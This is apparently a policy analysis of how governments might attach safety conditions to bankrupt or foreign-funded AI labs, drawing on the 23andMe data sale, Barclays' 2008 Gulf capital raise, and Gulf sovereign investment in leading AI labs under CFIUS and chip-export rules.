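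### Why the consent laws didn't stop the sale

23andMe and TTAM argued that bankruptcy law overrode the state laws, because 23andMe's privacy policy allowed it to sell customer data. Walsh rejected this, pointing out that other laws restrict sales of firearms, controlled substances and unregistered securities, and that nothing in the Bankruptcy Code suggested a seller could ignore them just because it was bankrupt. He saw no reason to treat personal data differently, though the question appeared to be new.

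But he also decided that the five states' laws didn't apply to this deal. 23andMe would move the data to a new subsidiary and sell the subsidiary to TTAM, rather than sell the data directly. Walsh held that the subsidiary wasn't an outsider under the laws, at least when the transfer was meant to keep the business running without harming customers. The laws also didn't regulate who owned a genetic-testing company, so TTAM could buy the subsidiary without asking anyone's permission.

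The states complained that this structure had the same result as a direct sale. Walsh didn't think the complaint was absurd, but he noted that 23andMe could also reach that result by putting to its creditors a reorganisation plan that would make TTAM the owner of 23andMe itself. The data would never leave the company, so the consent laws wouldn't apply. The company estimated that this would cost at least $20 million, because it would take several months and the business was losing money.

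The reorganisation plan was in effect the company's outside option in its dispute with the states, and it roughly limited what the states could demand. If they had insisted on security measures costing $5 million, the company and TTAM would have been better off agreeing than switching to the plan. But if they had insisted on asking millions of customers for consent, the company and TTAM would have switched, because doing so would probably have avoided far more than $20 million in lost business. Walsh expected them to switch in that case, which was one of his reasons for not imposing the ombudsman's consent requirement himself.

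Bloomberg Government's *23andMe's Genetic Data Sale Shifts Privacy Scrutiny to Buyer* (2025) describes the ruling as exposing loopholes in privacy law. However, Walsh relied heavily on TTAM keeping the same staff, business and privacy policy. The states had reserved their right to object to a sale to Regeneron, and Walsh never had to decide whether the same structure would have worked for a drug company that wanted the data for a new purpose.

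### What the states obtained

Besides keeping 23andMe's existing privacy policy, TTAM accepted some further duties:

- It would let customers delete their accounts and data, or opt out of research, permanently.
- It would comply with privacy laws even where non-profits are exempt.
- It would not share personal information with insurance companies.
- It accepted limits on future mergers, bankruptcy deals and sales of assets.
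- It would set up an independent privacy advisory board and pay for two years of identity-theft monitoring.

The sale order also required independent outside audits, with confidential summaries available to state regulators on request, according to White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Issues Order Approving 23andMe Sale*. The court ordered these audits even though the buyer was receiving no public money, and a comparable audit of an AI lab's security would be a real safety condition.

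Many states then dropped their opposition. A lawyer for Oregon told OPB that the outcome would satisfy the states' concerns because the data would stay under the same management and protections. *Attorney General Brown Announces Multistate Settlement of Bankruptcy Claims Against 23andMe*, from the Maryland Attorney General's Office, also lists stronger data security and risk analysis among the terms.

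It is unclear how much of this resulted from the states' laws. Wojcicki may have wanted to reassure customers anyway, and the parties disagreed about how useful some of the promises were and whether certain states already required them. But the privacy promises added to the existing policy would not have applied if the company had used the slower reorganisation plan. This suggests TTAM offered them at least partly to get the sale approved quickly.

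Customers also had some power. About 1.9 million of them, roughly one in eight, deleted their accounts between the bankruptcy filing and the sale hearing. 23andMe already offered deletion, so they did not have to win an objection in court first.

### California's appeal

Walsh approved the sale on 27 June 2025 and gave opponents ten days to seek a stay. California appealed. A district judge briefly paused the sale, then refused to block it, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Sale to Proceed as California Continues Appeal* (2025). The federal appeals court also refused, according to Paul, Weiss' *23andMe Wins Eighth Circuit Decision Allowing Sale to Move Forward*, and the last pause expired on 12 July.

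California continued its main appeal after the sale closed. On 29 September 2026 the district court ruled that the state lacked standing to challenge the sale and left in place the finding that TTAM had bought in good faith (Atkins 2026, *23andMe Beats Calif.'s Bankruptcy Sale Privacy Challenge*). Three weeks later California agreed to drop any further appeal as part of a $6 million settlement that also covered its data breach claims (Knauth 2026, *California settles 23andMe data breach claims for $6 million*). The settlement still needed court approval when the state announced it.

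The other states did no better on money. In a July motion, the Plan Administration Trust (2026), which handles claims against what remains of the old company, reported that 42 governments had claimed about $100 billion over the breach and had agreed to accept $18 million. The agreement didn't release the buyer, so states can still take action against it if it mishandles the data. But California, which held out for consent, got the same buyer and sale terms as the states that had settled.

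### Would either power work for AI weights?

CFIUS would have no say if a bankrupt AI lab went to a purely American buyer. A123's solution of selling the defence unit separately would also be hard to repeat, because a lab may use the same weights for its military and civilian customers. Giving an American company the defence contracts would do little to protect the model if another buyer received a copy.

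If the buyer were domestic, the federal government would have to rely on rights it already held under other arrangements. A right to approve transfers under an earlier grant would apply whatever the buyer's nationality. A contractor also generally needs the government's consent to transfer a federal contract to another company. That consent would be valuable if the lab earned much of its revenue from such contracts, but a buyer that wanted only the weights could buy them without the contracts.

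Walsh's ruling is more promising for states. The genetic privacy laws are irrelevant to most AI models, but his reasoning about general restrictions on sales isn't limited to personal data. If a state prohibited anyone from transferring the weights of a highly capable model to a company without approved security, then under his reasoning a bankrupt lab would normally have to obey that law too. The decision doesn't bind judges in Delaware, where Character.AI filed, but Walsh relied partly on a 1997 decision by the federal appeals court that covers Delaware. That case concerned a state law against selling certain legal claims.

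Such a law would need to avoid the gaps that 23andMe used. It would have to cover a change in the lab's ownership as well as a transfer of the weights, or the lab could put the weights in a subsidiary and sell that. It would also have to apply to solvent companies, because bankruptcy law overrides some restrictions that apply only when a company becomes insolvent. It should cover licences as well as sales.

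Even a carefully written law might not stop a transfer made under a reorganisation plan. The Bankruptcy Code allows some transactions under a plan despite other laws, and Walsh noted that two federal appeals courts, including the one covering Delaware, had read this power as overriding certain restrictions on transfers. A lab might therefore be able to avoid needing the state's approval by using a plan, which is slower than a sale. The state would still have some leverage, because the lab would make some concessions to avoid the delay.

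A state could instead regulate whoever holds the weights. A duty to protect them from theft, for example, would apply to the new owner whether it bought the assets or the company, or acquired the company through a bankruptcy plan. Such a rule's reach would depend on its wording. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model or started to, so a buyer that only ran purchased weights might not be covered.

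The two approaches would give a state different kinds of power. A duty on the holder would protect the weights without bargaining, but only in ways the legislature had anticipated. A requirement to get an agency's approval would let officials negotiate conditions for a particular buyer, such as outside tests or limits on access. In 23andMe's case, millions of customers would each have had to consent, and none could have negotiated for the others.

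## Barclays, 2008: Gulf money in place of a government rescue

In October 2008, during the financial crisis, the British government offered its large banks new capital, with conditions on dividends, pay, lending and the choice of directors. Three banks accepted. Barclays declined and raised £7.05 billion privately, mostly from investors in Qatar and Abu Dhabi. It probably paid more than the government would have charged, and the difference gives a rough idea of how much a company will pay to avoid a government's conditions.

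### The government's offer

The government announced its rescue offer on 8 October. That weekend the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which then supervised British banks, tested how each bank would cope with a severe downturn and told it how much capital to add. Banks could find the money themselves or ask the state, which had set aside £25 billion and was willing to provide another £25 billion. The state would mainly buy preference shares, which pay a fixed return ahead of ordinary shares, in this case about 12% a year. It could also underwrite a bank's issue of ordinary shares.

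The main conditions for a bank that took state capital appear in the European Commission's *Financial Support Measures to the Banking Industry in the UK* (2008):

- It would pay its directors no cash bonuses for 2008 and would review how it paid staff.
- It would work with the government on appointing new independent directors, with more of them if it took more money.
- For three years it would keep lending to homeowners and small businesses at 2007 levels or above.
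- It would support schemes to help people struggling with their mortgages.
- It would accept a limit on the growth of the banking sector's balance sheets.

The government also told Barclays that it couldn't pay dividends on ordinary shares until it had repaid any preference shares.

Eight institutions, including Barclays, said they would take part in the scheme, which committed them to strengthening their capital but not to taking state money. On 13 October, Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS), HBOS and Lloyds TSB accepted £37 billion between them, according to HM Treasury's *Treasury statement on financial support to the banking industry* (2008). HBOS and Lloyds TSB were about to merge, and Lords Hansard records that the government would appoint two directors to the merged bank and might own about 44% of it.

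In Barclays' *General Meeting Statement* (2008), chairman Marcus Agius said that some banks had to use government-backed capital immediately, while Barclays could choose how and when to raise its own. The banks received the same offer in the same week, and those with the worst alternatives accepted the conditions, as the bargaining model predicts.

### Who invested, and on what terms

Barclays rejected state capital before it had secured a replacement. On 13 October it said it expected to raise more than £6.5 billion from investors, though it had an agreement in principle for only £1 billion. Its *Update on capital, dividend and current trading* (2008) acknowledged that if the plan failed, Barclays could still go to the government, but perhaps on worse terms.

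The plan nearly failed. On 22 October, Abu Dhabi's state-owned International Petroleum Investment Company (IPIC) decided not to invest because it thought Barclays was "beyond saving", according to *PCP v Barclays Judgment* (Waksman, 2021), the ruling in a later lawsuit over the deal. Sheikh Mansour, IPIC's chairman and a member of Abu Dhabi's royal family, was still interested in investing personally. The next day, the Qatari investors temporarily withdrew, and Barclays improved its terms.

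The deal that Barclays (2008) announced on 31 October consisted mainly of reserve capital instruments and convertible notes. The reserve capital instruments were a kind of permanent debt that paid 14% a year until June 2019. The notes paid 9.75% and would turn into ordinary shares by the end of June 2009, at 22.5% below the recent average share price. The Gulf buyers of the reserve instruments also got warrants, for almost nothing, to buy up to £3 billion of new shares at the undiscounted average price over the next five years.

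The table shows the final amounts, after the Gulf investors had given up some of the reserve instruments to other institutions.

| Investor | Reserve instruments | Convertible notes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar Holding, part of Qatar's sovereign fund | £1.25bn | £0.5bn | £1.75bn |
| Challenger, a Qatari investment vehicle | none | £0.3bn | £0.3bn |
| Companies representing Sheikh Mansour, later owned by IPIC | £1.25bn | £2bn | £3.25bn |
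| Other institutions | £0.5bn | £1.25bn | £1.75bn |
| Total | £3bn | £4.05bn | £7.05bn |

If the Gulf investors converted all their notes and used all their warrants, they would own nearly a third of Barclays. IPIC took over the Abu Dhabi investment in November, before the money was due. It sold in June 2009 for a profit of £1.3 billion (Waksman, 2021, *Executive Summary of Judgment*).

### The price of avoiding the conditions

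On the simplest comparison, Barclays would pay 14% on its £3 billion of reserve instruments, or £420 million a year. The same amount of the government's preference shares, at 12%, would have cost it £360 million a year, which is £60 million less.

That comparison leaves out tax. Interest on the reserve instruments reduced Barclays' tax bill, and the bank estimated that the instruments cost it about 10% after tax. Dividends on preference shares normally don't reduce tax. On that basis, the private money was about £60 million a year cheaper.

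But the coupon doesn't include the cost of the warrants. Roger Jenkins, the executive who led the talks with Qatar, told colleagues on 23 October that a 14% coupon with warrants would cost 17–18%, which he considered too large a premium over the government's rate. Barclays agreed to the coupon and the warrants anyway. It also agreed to pay Qatar Holding £280 million over five years under an advisory contract that it didn't disclose.

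| What the yearly cost of £3 billion includes | Barclays | Government, at 12% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coupon, before tax | £420m | £360m | £60m more |
| Coupon, after tax | about £300m | £360m | about £60m less |
| Coupon and warrants, on Jenkins' estimate, before tax | £510m–£540m | £360m | £150m–£180m more |
| The same, plus the undisclosed fee | £566m–£596m | £360m | £206m–£236m more |

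The tax saving on the coupon would reduce the last figure to about £90 million to £120 million. The extra cost can therefore be estimated at £90 million to £240 million a year for the first five years, or three to eight percentage points. This estimate is rough because the warrants' value was one executive's estimate and the advisory fee also helped to secure Qatar's purchase of the convertible notes.

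Two other differences probably made the private deal more expensive. Barclays could have redeemed the government's preference shares at any time, but it had no right to redeem the reserve instruments until June 2019. By then it would have paid about £4.4 billion in interest on them, based on the payment dates in Barclays' *Prospectus* (2008). The government also wanted a discount of only 10% on ordinary shares, and existing shareholders would have had the first chance to buy. At the share price Barclays used, its larger discount on £4.05 billion of notes gave the buyers about £730 million more in shares than a 10% discount would have.

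### Was it the conditions that Barclays wanted to avoid?

On 8 October, the board said it preferred not to take government capital because it expected constraints on dividends, operational flexibility and executive pay, according to the *Final Notice* (2024), a ruling by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the successor to the FSA. When Agius explained the decision to shareholders in November, he discussed dividends, the pressure to favour British customers, control over risk, and future returns, but didn't give executive pay as a reason. Shareholders might reasonably have wondered whether directors were spending the company's money partly to protect their own pay.

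Barclays then did some of what the government's conditions would have required. It cancelled its final dividend for 2008, saving about £2 billion, and its executive directors gave up their bonuses for that year. Agius also said that Barclays had increased its lending to British homeowners and small businesses. The conditions might therefore have changed little at first. Agius was probably more worried about later years, because the government expected its terms to last until at least 2011 and most of Barclays' growth had come from investment banking and business abroad.

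Barclays also had commercial reasons to refuse government money. Agius said customers in many countries might leave if the government became a major shareholder. Raising private money also set Barclays apart from the banks the state had rescued. So even if the board thought the extra cost was worthwhile, Barclays was paying partly to protect its reputation and business, not just to avoid the government's conditions.

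The shareholder adviser PIRC thought the deal was no better than Treasury capital and did not share the board's fear of state interference, according to Gulf News' *Barclays fundraiser under fire*. FinanceAsia's *Barclays pays dearly for independence* reported that Barclays' shares fell 13% on the day of the announcement.

On 18 November, Barclays tried to calm its investors by offering institutions £500 million of the reserve instruments and putting the whole board up for re-election (Barclays, 2008). Shareholders approved the deal six days later. According to Barclays' *Result of General Meeting* (2008), between 85% and 87% of the votes cast supported each resolution, though holders of more than 500 million shares withheld their votes. Farrell's *Barclays board faces down shareholder outrage* (2008) reports that several small investors complained that the board had left them no choice.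 By then, rejecting the deal would have left Barclays looking for billions of pounds in a worse market and owing the Gulf investors their commissions.

### The payments Barclays did not disclose

Qatar invested in Barclays in June 2008 at 282p a share and lost heavily. In October it wanted terms that would make its two investments together equivalent to buying at 130p. Barclays' managers calculated that this required at least £600 million of value, about £200 million more than they could provide within the capital raising. The FCA found that the managers expected unfavourable comparisons with the cost of government capital if Barclays met the demand openly. Barclays used the advisory contract to make up most of the difference.

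Barclays had turned down the government's offer, but the offer still helped it by limiting what Qatar could charge in public. But Barclays had said publicly that it didn't expect to need the offer, so returning to it would have been embarrassing. On 30 October, the day before the announcement, Qatar asked for more, and Barclays raised the advisory fee from £185 million to £280 million.

The FCA found no serious attempt to work out whether Qatar's advice was worth £280 million. The board didn't know about that figure, and on 26 October it appears to have understood that the additional fee would be £115 million. The final price is therefore poor evidence of how much the board would knowingly have paid to avoid the conditions of a government rescue.

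Qatar also asked for a $2 billion loan, when Barclays was telling clients that it had stopped making unsecured loans until the new year. Senior executives overrode the bank's lending staff, and the loan grew to $3 billion. Waksman found that the loan was part of the price of Qatar's investment, but did not find that Barclays intended it to fund the investment or that Qatar used it that way. So the Gulf money came with conditions too, but they served the investor's commercial interests.

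The state took 16 years to finish dealing with the undisclosed payments. The Serious Fraud Office charged Barclays and four former executives, including Jenkins, in 2017. Courts dismissed the charges against the bank, and all four executives had been acquitted by February 2020.

In the civil case that Waksman heard, PCP Capital Partners, which had arranged the Abu Dhabi investment, said Barclays had falsely told PCP that it was getting the same deal as Qatar. Waksman found that Jenkins had said this knowing it was untrue, but awarded no damages because he thought PCP would have lost control of the investment anyway.

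The FCA had begun its own case in 2013 and paused it during the prosecutions. In November 2024 it fined Barclays £40 million after finding that the bank had acted recklessly and without integrity in its October 2008 disclosures. The fine was one-seventh of the advisory fee, and shareholders could not vote again as a result of it.

### What the state could still require

Barclays avoided the conditions attached to state capital, but the FSA still required it to raise over £6.5 billion. The FSA could require this because it supervised Barclays, and it also approved the bank's plan to raise the money. Barclays couldn't refuse and keep operating normally. The government therefore got a better-capitalised bank without buying any of its shares.

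The government also offered Barclays more limited help. The bank was eligible to borrow from the Bank of England and to buy government guarantees for its new debt. According to the European Commission, a bank that bought only guarantees would normally avoid the conditions on pay, directors and lending, but it would face the limit on growth and would have to submit a plan for borrowing without guarantees.

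The state had other ways to pursue its aims. The Gulf investors needed regulators' approval in several countries before they could take up all their shares. In November HM Treasury (2008) announced a panel to monitor lending by the whole industry, although monitoring is weaker than a promise to lend at 2007 levels. In February 2009 the House of Commons Treasury Committee questioned Barclays' chief executive, John Varley, alongside the heads of banks that had taken state capital. Parliament could make him explain the bank's decisions, but questioning him didn't subject Barclays to the conditions it had avoided.

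### Why an AI lab would be different

An AI lab has no equivalent of a banking licence, and no prudential supervisor can order it to become safer or close. If a distressed lab chose a sovereign investor over a public rescue, the government could lose its main chance to impose safety conditions, unless it had other laws to rely on.

The source of the money also mattered less for Barclays than it would for an AI lab. Capital from any source makes a bank safer because it absorbs losses, but new money doesn't make an AI lab's models safer, and the lab may spend it on training more capable ones. The British government could accept Barclays' choice because the private deal achieved the government's most important aim. A similar deal for an AI lab would not reassure a government concerned about the lab's security or testing.

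Barclays was not distressed in the usual sense. It described itself as profitable and well capitalised, and it needed the money largely because its supervisor had raised capital requirements. A lab that had run out of cash would have less time to find a sovereign investor and would probably have to accept worse terms.

Barclays was a listed company that had to publish prospectuses and win 75% of the votes cast, yet it concealed a £280 million payment. A private lab usually has far fewer disclosure duties, so a government might never learn what the lab's investors had asked for. To find out, the government would need the power to demand disclosure of side agreements and loans as well as the investment contract, preferably before the deal closed.

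## Gulf state investors in AI labs since 2024

Gulf money allowed Barclays to turn down a government's conditions. Since 2024, funds from some of the same states have become prominent investors in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three leading American AI labs. As far as the public record shows, none of the three was failing when it took the money, so these investments funded growth rather than rescues. But a distressed lab would probably approach the same investors, and the US government would have much the same powers over them.

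### What the funds own

MGX, the most active of these investors, has stakes in all three labs. The Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and the state fund Mubadala launched it in 2024, and its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). MGX also invests money from outside Abu Dhabi through a fund with investors from Asia, Europe and North America, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*.

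The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) first backed Anthropic in September 2025. Anthropic had previously ignored Middle Eastern sovereign wealth (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI*, 2025). QIA also joined an xAI round in September 2025 (Bloomberg, *Blue Owl, xAI Bets Boost Qatar Fund's $500 Billion US Pledge*, 2025).

Saudi state money has gone mainly to xAI. Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, invested $3 billion in xAI shortly before it merged with SpaceX, and Humain's stake became SpaceX shares, according to Fortune (2026). Humain called itself a "significant" minority shareholder. Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal's company, Kingdom Holding, had invested in xAI in 2024.

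The table lists the main funding rounds. It draws on the reports above, Khan's *Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX board meeting and reviews OpenAI and Altera deals* (2025), The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (2026), Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* and Zawya's *Qatar's QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*.

| Date | Lab | Round | Gulf investors | Source |
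|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2024 | xAI | Series C | QIA, Oman Investment Authority, Kingdom Holding | Fortune |
| 2025 | OpenAI | $300bn valuation | MGX | Khan |
| Sept 2025 | Anthropic | $13bn at $183bn | QIA | Bloomberg |
| Sept 2025 | xAI | $10bn at $200bn | QIA | Bloomberg |
| Jan–Feb 2026 | xAI | $20bn | MGX, Humain ($3bn) | The National, Fortune |
| Feb 2026 | Anthropic | $30bn at $380bn | MGX, as a co-leader | Gulf News |
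| Mar 2026 | OpenAI | $122bn | MGX, as a co-leader | The National |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65bn at $965bn | MGX, QIA | Semafor, Zawya |

MGX also bought OpenAI shares from employees, according to *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's first board meeting of 2026* (2026) from WAM, the UAE's state news agency. A purchase like that increases an investor's stake without giving the lab any money.

Humain's $3 billion was 15% of the round it joined, but most of the other amounts are undisclosed. Shortly before the February round, Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic's $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) reported that MGX was negotiating to invest hundreds of millions of dollars. If MGX invested that much, it supplied a few per cent of a round it co-led. When Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, MGX told The National that it had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion. Anthropic was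 worth between $1.7 trillion and $2 trillion that week, so MGX probably owned 1% to 2% of it.

A stake of that size gives MGX little formal power. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and a separate trust can elect most of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Neither MGX nor QIA has announced a board seat at Anthropic. Spark Capital is the only venture firm known to have one, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). The Gulf funds may have negotiated information rights in the private rounds, but the companies haven't published those contracts.

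Anthropic also didn't need Gulf money to survive, so it could turn down any investor who asked for too much. It had $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, after an operating loss of $693 million in the previous six months, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*.

### FTX's Anthropic shares

Gulf investors first bought into Anthropic through the bankruptcy of one of its shareholders, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX had invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2021 and collapsed the following year. In February 2024 a Delaware judge, John Dorsey, approved procedures for selling FTX's stake of about 7.8%, after FTX reached a compromise with customers who had objected, the American Bankruptcy Institute reported.

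Court filings the next month showed FTX selling about two-thirds of the shares to some two dozen buyers for $884 million. The largest buyer was Mubadala's ATIC Third International Investment Company, which paid about $500 million. The Dubai property group DAMAC bought shares for $50 million. Its chairman's investment chief called him with only a couple of hours left to bid, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. FTX sold the rest by June, raising about $1.3 billion in all. The money went to FTX's creditors rather than to Anthropic.

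CNBC's sources said in March 2024 that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers for FTX's shares in the company on national security grounds but had no objection to Mubadala. They also said that the shares carried no voting rights and that Anthropic's founders had a right to challenge prospective buyers. Anthropic didn't confirm this publicly.

If the report was right, Anthropic had a say over who could buy. The states had no such power in Character.AI's 2026 bankruptcy auction, where the judge accepted an opening bidder they had asked him to reject. Anthropic's founders already had a right to object when FTX went bankrupt, so they didn't have to persuade a judge that national security mattered more than the price. But a founders' right to object protects the public only while the founders want to use it, and Anthropic's attitude to Gulf money soon changed.

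### Anthropic's memo on dependence

In a July 2025 Slack message that *Wired* obtained, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told staff that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* reports that Amodei accepted that the investment would "enrich dictators". He thought "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle for running a business.

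He estimated that investors in the Middle East had $100 billion or more available, and he thought Anthropic would find it much harder to stay among the leading labs without some of it. He would have preferred that no lab take the money, but others already were. If Anthropic alone refused, he argued, it would fall behind and the Gulf states would still own parts of its rivals.

Amodei wanted purely financial investment, without control over the company. He still opposed building large data centres in the region, because a government with the hardware could use it for military purposes or to pressure democracies. He recognised that even an investor without votes could gain influence, because a company that hopes for more money in the next round may find it harder to refuse requests. He proposed to find out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to other demands, and to refuse those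 demands if the investors made them.

That plan depends on having other sources of money. By late 2026 Anthropic had cash reserves and access to the stock market, so the danger Amodei described was probably smaller for Anthropic than when he wrote. A distressed lab couldn't hold firm so easily. In 2008 the Qatari investors got better terms from Barclays after temporarily withdrawing, even though Barclays was profitable and had a government offer available.

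### When CFIUS can act

CFIUS can review a deal that gives a foreign investor control of a US business. Under the committee's rules, control means the power, with or without a majority of the shares, to decide important matters such as selling the company's main assets or appointing its senior managers. An investor with a small stake might get that power through a contract.

CFIUS can also review some investments that don't give control, if the company has critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A lab with many millions of users probably qualifies because of its data alone. The investor must get at least one of the following:

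- a seat on the board, a place as an observer, or the right to nominate someone to either;
- access to technical information that isn't public;
- a role in decisions about the technology or data, beyond voting its shares.

CFIUS has no authority over a small stake with none of these rights, even if it costs billions of dollars. Parties can change a deal to take advantage of this limit, as G42 and the chip company Cerebras did. In 2024, a CFIUS review of G42's investment in Cerebras delayed Cerebras' plan to list its shares. The two companies changed the deal to give G42 non-voting shares, and Cerebras announced in March 2025 that CFIUS had cleared it.

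Most filings are voluntary. A filing is compulsory if a foreign state owns at least 49% of an investor that is acquiring at least 25% of the votes in such a company. It is also compulsory if exporting the company's technology to the investor's country would require a licence and the investor gets control or one of the listed rights. The Biden administration's last export rule would have required licences for the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A lab's weights therefore don't necessarily make a filing compulsory.

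CFIUS can investigate a deal within its authority even after it closes. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the committee had forced a venture fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco to sell its shares in Rain AI, a small Californian chip designer. Investors often file voluntarily to avoid that risk. Because filings are confidential, the public can't tell whether MGX or QIA filed over their stakes in the three labs.

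CFIUS would probably have more authority over a Gulf investment in a failing lab than in a healthy one. Anthropic could raise money without giving up control, but a fund rescuing a failing lab would want to see its technical plans and supervise its spending, and might ask for a board seat or a quarter of the votes. Those terms let CFIUS act. A loan might postpone a review, because the rules don't usually treat an ordinary loan as an investment, and the committee may not count convertible notes as shares until conversion is close. A Gulf fund could therefore keep a lab running for some months before anyone had to file with the committee.

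### What CFIUS can ask for, and how quickly

CFIUS negotiates security terms, known as mitigation agreements, in a minority of cases. Mondaq's *Annual Report Shows CFIUS Remains Busy In 2025* reports that the committee reviewed 347 deals that year and attached conditions to 25. Investors from the UAE submitted 18 full notices, the third most of any country. The committee was monitoring 234 agreements and made 40 site visits, according to Mondaq's *Key Takeaways From The CFIUS Annual Report To Congress*.

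In July 2026 the Treasury published a list of the risks the committee encounters most often, with sample remedies. The eight categories, listed in Mondaq's *Treasury Launches Consolidated CFIUS Website With Slate Of New Features*, include cybersecurity, personal data, product integrity and technology transfer. Protecting a lab's weights from a foreign shareholder would fit easily under technology transfer. Requiring tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be harder to justify, because the committee's conditions must address risks that arise from the investment, and the model may be equally dangerous whoever owns the shares.

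President Trump's February 2025 investment policy adds another difficulty, because it says mitigation agreements should generally consist of concrete steps that companies can finish within a set time, rather than permanent and expensive duties. A lab could move its model weights to a more secure system by a deadline, but incident reporting and repeated outside tests are useful only if they continue.

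The same policy called for a fast track for investors from friendly countries. The Treasury ran a pilot with selected repeat investors in the second half of 2025. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* that in September 2026 an official expected the full programme to begin in 2027. So Gulf funds had no general right to faster approval in 2026, though some may have taken part in the pilot.

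The proposed criteria concern an investor's record with CFIUS and its ties to sanctioned parties or adversary countries (Cleary Trade Watch, 2026). They don't name eligible countries. Investors would need to have filed often enough, and each affiliated entity covered by an application would have to qualify (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). MGX might therefore have to show that both it and any affiliates in its application meet the criteria.

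If Gulf funds qualify for the programme, they would become a better alternative to a public rescue. A full CFIUS review normally takes 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45, which may be longer than a lab running out of money can wait.

### What Washington obtained from G42

The United States can also put pressure on Gulf investors through chip exports. Since 2023 companies have needed a licence from the Commerce Department to export Nvidia's most advanced AI chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. The Gulf states want large numbers of these chips, and the department has wide discretion to refuse licences or attach conditions to them.

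In April 2024, Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42, the company that helped to launch MGX. Microsoft got a minority stake and a board seat for its president, Brad Smith. G42 had worked with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, and the chairman of a congressional committee had asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42. Around the time of the deal, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies and promised to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. American officials had pressed G42 to break with China in exchange for access to American technology.

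Microsoft and G42 also signed a binding agreement with assurances to both governments. The companies developed it in consultation with those governments and said it covered compliance with rules on trade, security, responsible AI and business integrity. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could take G42 to arbitration in London and seek damages if it broke its commitments. The US government therefore relied heavily on Microsoft to enforce the agreement, although Microsoft had $1.5 billion invested in G42 and good commercial reasons to avoid a dispute.

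The companies haven't published the full agreement, so the phrase "responsible AI" could cover some duties about how models behave. The terms officials and executives described concerned China and the security of the technology. Later that year, the Commerce Department licensed chips for a Microsoft site in the UAE, and Axios reported that Microsoft had to keep out anyone working for a Chinese organisation. Such a rule may help protect model weights from theft, which makes it a limited safety condition, but it doesn't require anyone to test a model or report an accident.

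### What the later chip agreements added

In May 2025, during Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the United States and the UAE announced plans for a five-gigawatt data centre campus. G42 would build it, and American companies would operate much of its capacity. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones, with protections against the diversion of US technology. It also promised to pay for data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE. According to The National, OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and SoftBank are working with G42 on the first part, a one-gigawatt cluster called Stargate.

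After the plan was announced, the chips still needed export licences. The Commerce Department licensed exports for Microsoft's own UAE data centres in September 2025. In November it authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. That was a small part of what a one-gigawatt site would need, so both companies would need further approvals. Licensing in stages preserves some of the government's leverage, because a buyer that breaks the terms risks losing the next shipment.

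Qatar and the UAE joined a US-led declaration called Pax Silica in January 2026. Its members intend to cooperate on securing AI supply chains, from minerals to data centres. It isn't a binding treaty and doesn't remove the need for licences. Like the 2025 agreements, it concerns supply and protection from rivals, and its published aims don't include outside tests of models or limits on training.

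The agreements also gave Washington benefits besides security. The administration may have valued the UAE's promise to finance American data centres more than any testing requirement. The Gulf states could provide that financing without changing how anyone develops AI, and if anything it helps labs train larger models.

### Does the investor state gain influence too?

Gulf investment can give Washington more to lose by refusing chip export licences. The National reports that MGX plans to put up to 80% of its portfolio into US projects. If the administration denied the UAE chips, the US might lose some of that money, and Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia would lose business. These companies therefore have reason to lobby for licences on Abu Dhabi's behalf.

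Sheikh Tahnoon also has business links with the president's family. Khan mentions MGX's $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which MGX paid for in a stablecoin, a digital token with a fixed dollar value. The token came from World Liberty Financial, in which the Trump family has a large interest. In January 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon had agreed, days before Trump's inauguration, to buy 49% of World Liberty. The White House has denied any conflict of interest, and there is no public proof that the deals affected the chip licences. But the deals make it harder to assume that officials would bargain with MGX only in the public interest.

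Supporters of generous chip exports argue that the Gulf states could turn to Huawei if Washington asked for too much. In the bargaining model, Chinese chips are the Gulf states' outside option, but they were a poor one in 2025. A senior Commerce official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, mostly for use in China. G42 had also given up much of its Chinese business to get American technology. Washington could probably have asked for more than it did, at least until Chinese production increased.

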